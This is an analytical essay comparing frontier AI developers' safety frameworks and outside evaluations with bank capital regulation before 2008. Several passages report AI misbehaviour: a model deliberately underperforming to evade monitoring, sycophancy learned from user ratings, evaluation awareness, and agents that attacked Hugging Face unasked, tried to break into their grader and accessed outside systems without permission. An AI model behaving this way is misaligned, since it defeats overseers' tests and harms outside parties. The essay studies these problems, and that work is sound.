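OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy rules in both California and the EU. The framework sets three tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and forbids release if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring for it after release may work better than testing for it beforehand.

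This document defines an incident as catastrophic if it causes about 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the threshold in the Preparedness Framework is thousands of deaths. OpenAI uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the gravest risks, including where that approach goes beyond the law. Anthropic also handles legal definitions in separate compliance documents. Keeping legal compliance separate from a company's own approach to risk might protect its judgment, much as Goethebank kept its required calculations separate from its discussions of what could go badly wrong.

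### What an outside test establishes

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Private organizations such as METR and Apollo Research do similar work. The institute is not a regulator, and developers mostly decide which outsiders see a model and when. OpenAI's framework provides for third-party tests if the company thinks a release warrants them and suitable testers are available.

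A completed test shows what particular testers got one version of a model to do with the tools and time they had. If they watch it break into a well-defended system, they know it can, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a better method might succeed next month. This is why OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do.

The same is true of safeguards. Suppose testers make 100 independent attempts to get past a model's defenses and all of them fail. If each attempt had a 3% chance of success, that result would still occur about one time in 20, and about 30,000 of a million similar attempts by users would succeed. Attackers also learn from their failures, so the danger could be greater.

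A model may also recognize a test and hold back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in adversarial tests, when researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected. In other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than the earlier model. Even so, a low score is reassuring only if the testers have good reason to think the model performed as well as it could. Anthropic had already said in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

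Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In the other review, an outside reviewer examines the reasoning in Anthropic's published risk reports and identifies points of disagreement. The policy requires this second review only if either a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one. Anthropic describes the second review as an experiment because no established organizations or procedures exist for it. A director told only that "outside reviewers found no problems" would need to ask which review they had done.

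### How this compares with bank capital rules

| | Bank loans under Basel II's internal ratings-based approach | A frontier developer's safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the measure | International regulators write the formula and set the minimum | The developer writes the thresholds and chooses the tests; the EU code names the main risks |
| Who calculates it | The bank estimates defaults and losses | The developer runs the tests and judges the safeguards |
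| Who checks it | A supervisor approves the models and can demand more capital | The developer's own committees; some outside testers; auditors of compliance in Illinois from 2028 |
| What history it rests on | Records of past defaults, often without a full economic cycle | A few years of tests, and no catastrophe to check them against |
| What passing permits | More lending or higher dividends from the same capital | Release, or further development |
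| Who bears the loss | Shareholders first, then lenders and sometimes taxpayers | Investors, up to what the company is worth, and the people harmed |

Basel II let banks estimate the inputs to a common formula. Two banks that put the same default and loss estimates into the mortgage formula had to get the same capital requirement. Safety frameworks let developers write the thresholds as well, so two developers with the same evidence can reach different conclusions.

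Anthropic and OpenAI could disagree about whether the same model had crossed their thresholds for automated research without either company misreporting anything, because the thresholds differ. If automation tripled the pace of AI progress, that would probably cross Anthropic's threshold, which a doubling can trigger. It would fall short of OpenAI's corresponding measure of speed, which requires a new generation of models to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. OpenAI could still classify the model as Critical on other grounds, such as being a research agent better than any human scientist.

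German banks' estimates of the likelihood of default became too low once capital requirements depended on them, and researchers could show this by counting the defaults. Nobody can check an AI developer's estimate of the likelihood of a catastrophe that way. Smaller events, such as successful attempts to get around safeguards and incidents like the one that preceded OpenAI's pause, do provide some evidence.

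Capital also protects a bank's lenders, up to a point, when the bank has misjudged its loans. A safety framework includes no equivalent fund for losses. The nearest thing is a margin of caution. For example, OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it cannot rule out that the model has.

Developers' greater freedom can be defended because they know more about their models than any government does, and because a common formula written too early could have focused everyone on the wrong danger. Separate frameworks might also avoid the problem Daníelsson and colleagues saw in Basel II, where every firm would respond to the same measure at once. That advantage shrinks as developers copy one another, and OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that it borrowed from Anthropic and Meta.

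### Proposals that borrow from financial regulation

Several proposals would make AI regulation more like financial regulation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the large companies that build frontier AI rather than individual models. It criticizes SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, for using a training compute threshold to decide which models to cover. A new method can make such a threshold a poor guide to a model's capabilities shortly before or after it becomes law. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many larger models in mathematics and coding in 2024, but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

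Ball and Ramakrishnan propose instead that rules cover a company once it spends a certain amount on AI research or computing. The rules could then reach activities not tied to a single model, such as protecting research secrets and watching for employees who might sabotage safety systems. Companies would also find it harder to avoid the rules by redesigning a model to stay under a threshold. But Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the rules should require, and governments already regulated banks as whole companies before 2008.

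Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes an industry body under government supervision, like FINRA, which oversees American securities brokers. Each developer would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the supervising agency. Developers would fund the body and lend it staff to help write audit rules. The body could require every member to have experts test its models before release, so that a careful company would not lose customers to a hasty one.

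Such a body could afford specialists whom a government agency might struggle to hire. But some of the people writing the tests would come from the companies being tested. According to the proposal, the industry could capture the body, but developers already influence policy through lobbying that the public cannot see.

A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license the organizations that audit large developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. Licensing would put someone in charge of checking the auditors, though developers would still hire them.

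The strictest version would require an independent body to approve a model before release. Anthropic's recommendations lean that way, since it thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. This would resemble a supervisor's approval of a bank's credit model. It could stop a dangerous release, which an audit a year later cannot. Directors could also take comfort from the official approval, so what the body had examined would matter a great deal.

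Some proposals would add protection from lawsuits. An early version of California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have given developers a defense against certain injury claims if a private certifying body had approved the model. A voluntary scheme needs some reward to persuade companies to join. But a certificate with this reward would be worth money to a developer whether or not the model was safe, as the FSA's approval was to Northern Rock when the bank raised its dividend. People harmed by a certified model would also find it harder to recover their losses.

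## 2023 to 2026: whether the six mechanisms operate at frontier AI developers

Tests, audits and certificates displace judgment only if people inside the companies let them. The FSA could look for signs of this at RBS by reading board minutes and questioning directors. The evidence on frontier AI developers is thinner. Most of it comes from the companies' own accounts, former employees and one group of outside evaluators, and nearly all of it concerns OpenAI and Anthropic.

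| Mechanism | What produced it in banks | At frontier developers | What the verdict rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on a proxy | A number that everyone reported covered only part of the risk | Partly present | One release, documented by OpenAI itself |
| Comfort from approval | A supervisor's acceptance was worth money to the bank | Unknown | Companies cite outside testing in public; what executives conclude from it is a guess |
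| Diversion of effort | Rules with deadlines took up scarce specialists | Unknown | A former employee described overwork but blamed launches |
| Documentation in place of analysis | Inspectors judged a bank by its records | Absent in the best-documented case | Anthropic's private analysis went further than its public report |
| Designing to the rule | A lower reported risk saved capital | Partly present | AI models have tried to game tests; that companies do so is only an analogy |
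| Shift of responsibility | Each group assumed that another was watching | Partly present | Leaders acknowledge the danger but say much of the remedy depends on others |

### Good scores and uneasy testers

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed the problem before release.

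Automated tests of the model's behavior had looked good, as had an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some of the OpenAI experts who spent time talking to the model thought it felt slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the danger for a while. OpenAI released the model because of the good test results, despite the experts' unease, and later described this as "the wrong call".

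The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because one change in the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the test relied partly on the same kind of ratings. The model had learned to win users' approval, so it did well with them in the test. Bank regulators lost an independent check in much the same way when they adopted the banks' own risk models.

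This is a good example of reliance on a proxy, but a weak example of compliance displacing judgment. No law or supervisor required these tests, and they concerned a product's everyday behavior rather than catastrophic risks. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. There is also a simple commercial explanation, which is that users liked the update.

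OpenAI promised afterward to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the numbers looked good. That is the right lesson, but a promise is weak evidence of what managers will do when a rival is about to release something. The company's handling of Astra in August 2026 is better evidence, because OpenAI did not base the classification on a perfect benchmark score alone.

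Other tests will saturate too, as models get nearly everything right and the scores stop distinguishing a dangerous model from a very dangerous one. A saturated score is harder to trust blindly because it no longer helps anyone decide, so someone has to make a judgment. At present, that person works for a company that wants to release the model. Anthropic has already reached this point with its threshold for automated research.

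Anthropic has been open about the limits of a newer kind of measure. Its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside a model, has built tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and the company already uses monitors based on such tools. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in the team's *Interpretability team priorities update* that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. UBS's risk controllers, by contrast, sent senior managers optimistic reports until mid-2007. Publishing a measure's limits at least makes it harder for a company's executives to mistake the measure for safety.

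### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside every frontier developer, with the kind of access employees have. They could then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent.

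Anthropic has tried this with METR. METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. The team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, so the review took about six months of one person's work. Citibank needed a rescue even though its resident examiners outnumbered that team by more than ten to one.

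Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It could still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company's redactions removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

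That is a reasonable justification, since publishing how to make faster progress would defeat the purpose of a safety review. But outsiders must largely trust METR's conclusions, as bank investors had to trust the FSA's approval of a credit model. METR acknowledged this at the top of its report, whereas readers of Northern Rock's half-year results could not have known that the FSA was unhappy with the bank's stress tests.

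Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervisors. He argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it evaluates, and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. As evidence of that closeness, he quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. He suggests that an accountant with similar ties would often have to withdraw from an audit.

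Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out a narrower test of independence, under which evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR could meet that test and still fail Gyges's. Gyges is right about authority, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. But authority achieved little at Bear Stearns or RBS, where supervisors saw some of the dangers and did not act on them. METR cannot stop anything at Anthropic, but it did publish a disagreement with the company over a safety threshold.

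So the conditions for taking comfort from approval are emerging, and AI companies already use outside evaluation to reassure the public, much as RBS used the FSA's name. In October 2026, when a departing employee attacked OpenAI's safety culture, the company replied with a list of improvements that included more work with third-party evaluators. AI companies also promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a non-binding pledge.

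None of this evidence shows whether executives reassure themselves in the same way. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR reviewed only the section of Anthropic's risk report on automated research. A director who remembered this as "METR said the risk was low" would give the review far too much weight. RBS's directors made a mistake of this kind about ABN AMRO's supervisors, but it is unknown whether anyone at Anthropic has done so.

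Some proposals would make the mistake easier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework under which CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The developer could then truthfully say it had completed the government's process, even if the government had not finished testing.

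Anthropic's position on liability, however, suggests that it does not want official approval mainly for its legal value, since a developer that did would ask for protection from liability. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) said that complying with a federal safety regime should not confer immunity or a safe harbor under state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei likewise arguing in November that a company that fails to take reasonable care should pay for the harm even if it followed the rules. Anthropic has given up nothing so far by taking this position, because no such federal regime exists.

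### Too busy to consider big changes

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years at the company and explained why in an essay in *The Atlantic*. He considered staying to fight for change, but he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's quotations from the essay.

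Robinson's job was to document safety, but it left no time to pursue large worries about safety. This resembles the crowding-out that the FSA described under Basel II, except that the essay doesn't blame compliance. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarizes the complaint as a sprint from launch to launch that leaves too little room for care. The number of reports depended on the number of launches, so Robinson would have had half as many to write if OpenAI had released half as many models.

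Robinson did not think more rules would be enough, either. He wanted frontier developers to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with backups for every human error and slow, careful planning. He also said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of flying planes safely, running reactors or "helping the financial system grow without collapsing". Lacking people who have seen complicated systems fail is a different problem from having such people and overloading them with paperwork.

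OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to". Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) supports this, reporting that OpenAI delayed a model release over safety concerns, and The News International says the company also stopped training its most advanced models. These decisions cost money, and a company with no risk judgment would not have made them. But they don't fully answer Robinson's complaint, which was about how the company works between emergencies.

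One employee's account is limited evidence, and Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm. But he led the reports, so he could see better than most how safety work competed with deadlines.

Emergencies can also absorb effort. Bot Mutiny reports that after OpenAI's agents gained access to outside systems without permission, the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of records for similar activity. The review is necessary, and regulators would rightly complain if OpenAI skipped it, but while people are reconstructing what agents did last spring, they are not working out what future agents might do.

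Compliance work may become a serious burden once New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January. Nobody can tell how much the new duties will displace risk judgment until developers have worked under them for a while.

### When reports cost almost nothing to write

AI developers have a remedy that banks lacked in 2006, because their own products can do much of the paperwork. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI agents will be able to run safety tests, file transparency reports, track new laws, train employees and correspond with regulators. Some tasks would stay expensive, because certain tests need human attackers, data centers need human guards, and if a law makes a developer wait six months, automation cannot shorten the wait.

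The paper proposes "automatability triggers", under which a rule would take effect only once AI could do most of the work of complying with it. It cites an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labor costs on regulatory tasks. For a company with 5,000 equally paid employees, that would be the work of 67 people. Though this share is small, saving that work could still matter if the 67 include the few people who understand the models well enough to question a safety case.

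Faster compliance would reduce the diversion of effort only if companies used the time saved to think about risk. Robinson's account suggests they might use it to work on the next launch instead.

Automation could also make documentation a worse guide to whether anyone has done any analysis. When a credit officer had to fill in a form, the completed form at least showed that a person had spent time on the loan. If one AI system tests a model, a second writes the report and a third checks it for completeness, the file may be complete even though no human has considered anything in it. The paper suggests that regulators could accept a properly run automated workflow as evidence of compliance. An auditor might then confirm every figure in a safety report without finding out whether anyone at the company was worried. This is an inference from Michael Power's work on audit trails, since no developer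 is known to have automated the work to this extent.

The evidence on present practice is more encouraging. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that although Anthropic's safety documents run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". METR read the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which created an unusual opportunity to compare it with the public version.

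The report covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version said the speedup was large, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a best estimate just under two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

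At Fraser, the bank in Mikes's study that measured everything, directors saw an economic capital figure but nothing of the two-year argument that had produced it. Anthropic's staff did write down their doubts and gave the document to an outsider who might object, so documentation had not replaced analysis in this case. But the public version left out the part that a worried reader would most have wanted. Anthropic can fairly reply that its best estimate was under two and that the published sentence was accurate.

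### Just under a factor of two

The figure mattered because a doubling can trigger Anthropic's threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the July models carried little risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is one of the best-documented disputes over whether a developer has applied its own framework correctly.

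The data are inconclusive. METR's separate assessment three months later used an index that combines results from many tests, and found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4.

Part of any speedup also comes from hiring and buying more computers, which a test of automation should exclude. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the recent acceleration. If the overall rate of progress had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, which is below the threshold. METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, which would put the figure for AI alone at about 1.2 or 2.6, assuming the same 80% share. Given that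 range, honest people could easily disagree about whether the threshold had been met.

This kind of discretion is dangerous because dishonest people could use it in the same way as honest ones. Once German banks' capital requirements depended on their default estimates, those estimates erred in the banks' favor. Anthropic had a modest reason to prefer a figure below two, since crossing that threshold can make an outside review compulsory.

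But Anthropic gave METR the private report anyway, along with much other data, and METR used them to disagree with the company. A bank trying to hide a shaded estimate would be very unlikely to ask its supervisor to recalculate it. Nothing in the public record shows that Anthropic chose its number to stay under the threshold, but a shaded estimate might never be discovered, because there is nothing like a bank's record of defaults to check it against.

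There is more direct evidence of gaming by the AI models themselves. Before OpenAI's August pause, a group of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei writes that the agents also tried to break into the grader, the system that evaluated their performance.

A model can also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers can encourage this behavior in training without intending to, just as OpenAI encouraged flattery by using thumbs-up ratings.

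Somebody at a bank had to know where the gap in a rule was in order to exploit it. At an AI developer, the model may be the only party that "knows" where the gap in a test is, in whatever sense a model can, while everyone in the company reads the result in good faith. The same test can then involve both exploitation and sincere belief, which seemed to exclude each other in banking. Something similar happened at banks when a trading desk's flattering figure reached a trusting board, but an inquiry could question the traders afterward.

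### Who is supposed to worry

AI developers so far have fewer layers of oversight than UBS, where people in each layer trusted the next. The OpenAI executives who make the final decision on a release can't tell themselves that a regulator has accepted the risk, because no regulator has to accept it.

It is less clear how much influence the safety staff have. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists departures including the heads of safety systems and ethics and a former leader of AI safety teams. The Next Web adds that OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024 and its successor, the Mission Alignment team, in February 2026. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the Superalignment team, wrote on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

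Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left as OpenAI was merging safety with research. The Next Web quotes a stated aim of giving, presumably, the safety staff a "more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". The banking evidence could support arguments for or against the merger. Working more closely with the people who build models might give safety staff the influence that HBOS's risk function lacked. It might also take away their independence, which SEC staff doubted that risk managers had at Bear Stearns. Closeness won't help much if researchers can assume that the safety staff are dealing with the risks.

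Frequent departures are a bad but ambiguous sign in either case. HBOS's Paul Moore lost his job after he warned the board, while other people leave because they are tired or have a better offer. Axios's list does not establish why each person on it left.

AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) recommends that developers copy financial firms by giving each type of risk a single named owner and having the owners meet regularly as a committee. It also recommends both internal and external auditors, so that two independent groups look for weaknesses. Naming an owner is a sensible way to make sure each risk is someone's responsibility. But these structures are not enough on their own. The banks that failed in 2008 had plenty of risk committees and auditors, and at RBS the risk committee's members often missed its meetings.

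Embedded evaluators could create a similar problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes them among five principles for a law on frontier AI. An engineer who notices something odd might say nothing, assuming that METR's embedded evaluators have already seen it. This is an inference from banks, where some sociologists think that appointing a risk officer made other managers less careful. There is no sign yet of it happening at Anthropic. Amodei's insistence that companies stay liable for harm is a partial safeguard.

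Developers' leaders openly say that much of the remedy depends on others. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but Amodei's second and third steps need other companies and governments to agree on limits. The company's framework makes a similar distinction between what it will do alone and what requires others to act. Robinson likewise concluded that much of the incentive for safety would have to come from outside the company.

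In banks, the people taking the risks left others to worry about them. AI executives discuss their worries publicly, but they still leave part of the job of acting on the risks to others. Competition between developers gives them a real excuse, though a cautious bank could have said the same about its rivals in 2007. OpenAI's pause in August shows that a developer can sometimes stop on its own for at least two weeks.

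### How far the comparison with banks holds

Enough banks failed that researchers could find out which measures had missed the danger. There are only about five frontier developers, and none has caused a catastrophe, so researchers can't test the developers' thresholds this way. The conduct of two companies over three years can show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is or whether it matters.

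OpenAI has an argument for managing without a long record. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes its case for "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems one after another and using each to learn how to make the next one safe. Robinson objected that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which get bigger as the systems become more capable. Who is right depends on whether the failures stay small enough to learn from. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, developers may have few chances left to learn from small failures.

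The technology also changes much faster than mortgages did. A new model can make the last risk assessment obsolete within months, as AI Frontiers points out. If METR's estimate is right and Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, an annual audit now has to cover about as much change as two years used to bring. This speed may be healthy in one respect, because no AI benchmark lasts long enough to earn the trust that VaR did. Banks used VaR for a decade before the crisis, long enough for people to forget that it was a rough guide. But evaluators with two and a half full-time staff could fall behind quickly.

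Developers also have no single number like the 8% capital ratio. Without one, a board can less easily mistake meeting a ratio for being safe, and a company can less easily make its whole business look good by adjusting one input. But outsiders also have a harder time noticing that a developer is unusually reckless. A bank's leverage ratio was crude, but analysts could use it to compare two banks.

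Two further differences make a false sense of safety more dangerous in AI than in banking. Some of the people who might misuse a model look for whatever its tests missed, whereas a homeowner who stops paying the mortgage isn't trying to defeat the bank's credit model. Much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people with no connection to the company, so its investors have less reason than a bank's shareholders to fear one.

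The most striking difference from the banks is how openly people in the AI industry talk about danger. Northern Rock told investors that its lending carried little risk, whereas Anthropic's chief executive has said publicly that the industry must slow down. According to The News International, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and was later chief scientist at the British government's AI institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI causes human extinction at around 50%. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit, accusing the companies of "gambling with our lives".

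This is hard to reconcile with the sincere-belief reading, in which the people in charge think that passing the tests makes them safe. It is much weaker evidence against the other mechanisms, since supervisors also worried about Bear Stearns, RBS and SVB but did not act in time. Expressing concern is also easy, and Amodei notes that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. The delayed releases and paused training runs are stronger evidence of risk judgment because the companies had to give something up.

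Amodei writes that with the right choices the industry can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz replies that the head of a company racing to build the technology has to believe this, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low for what is coming. Unlike RBS's directors before the ABN AMRO bid, Anthropic's staff express worry at length and in public, but they work at a company whose strategy depends on concluding that it can build the next model safely.
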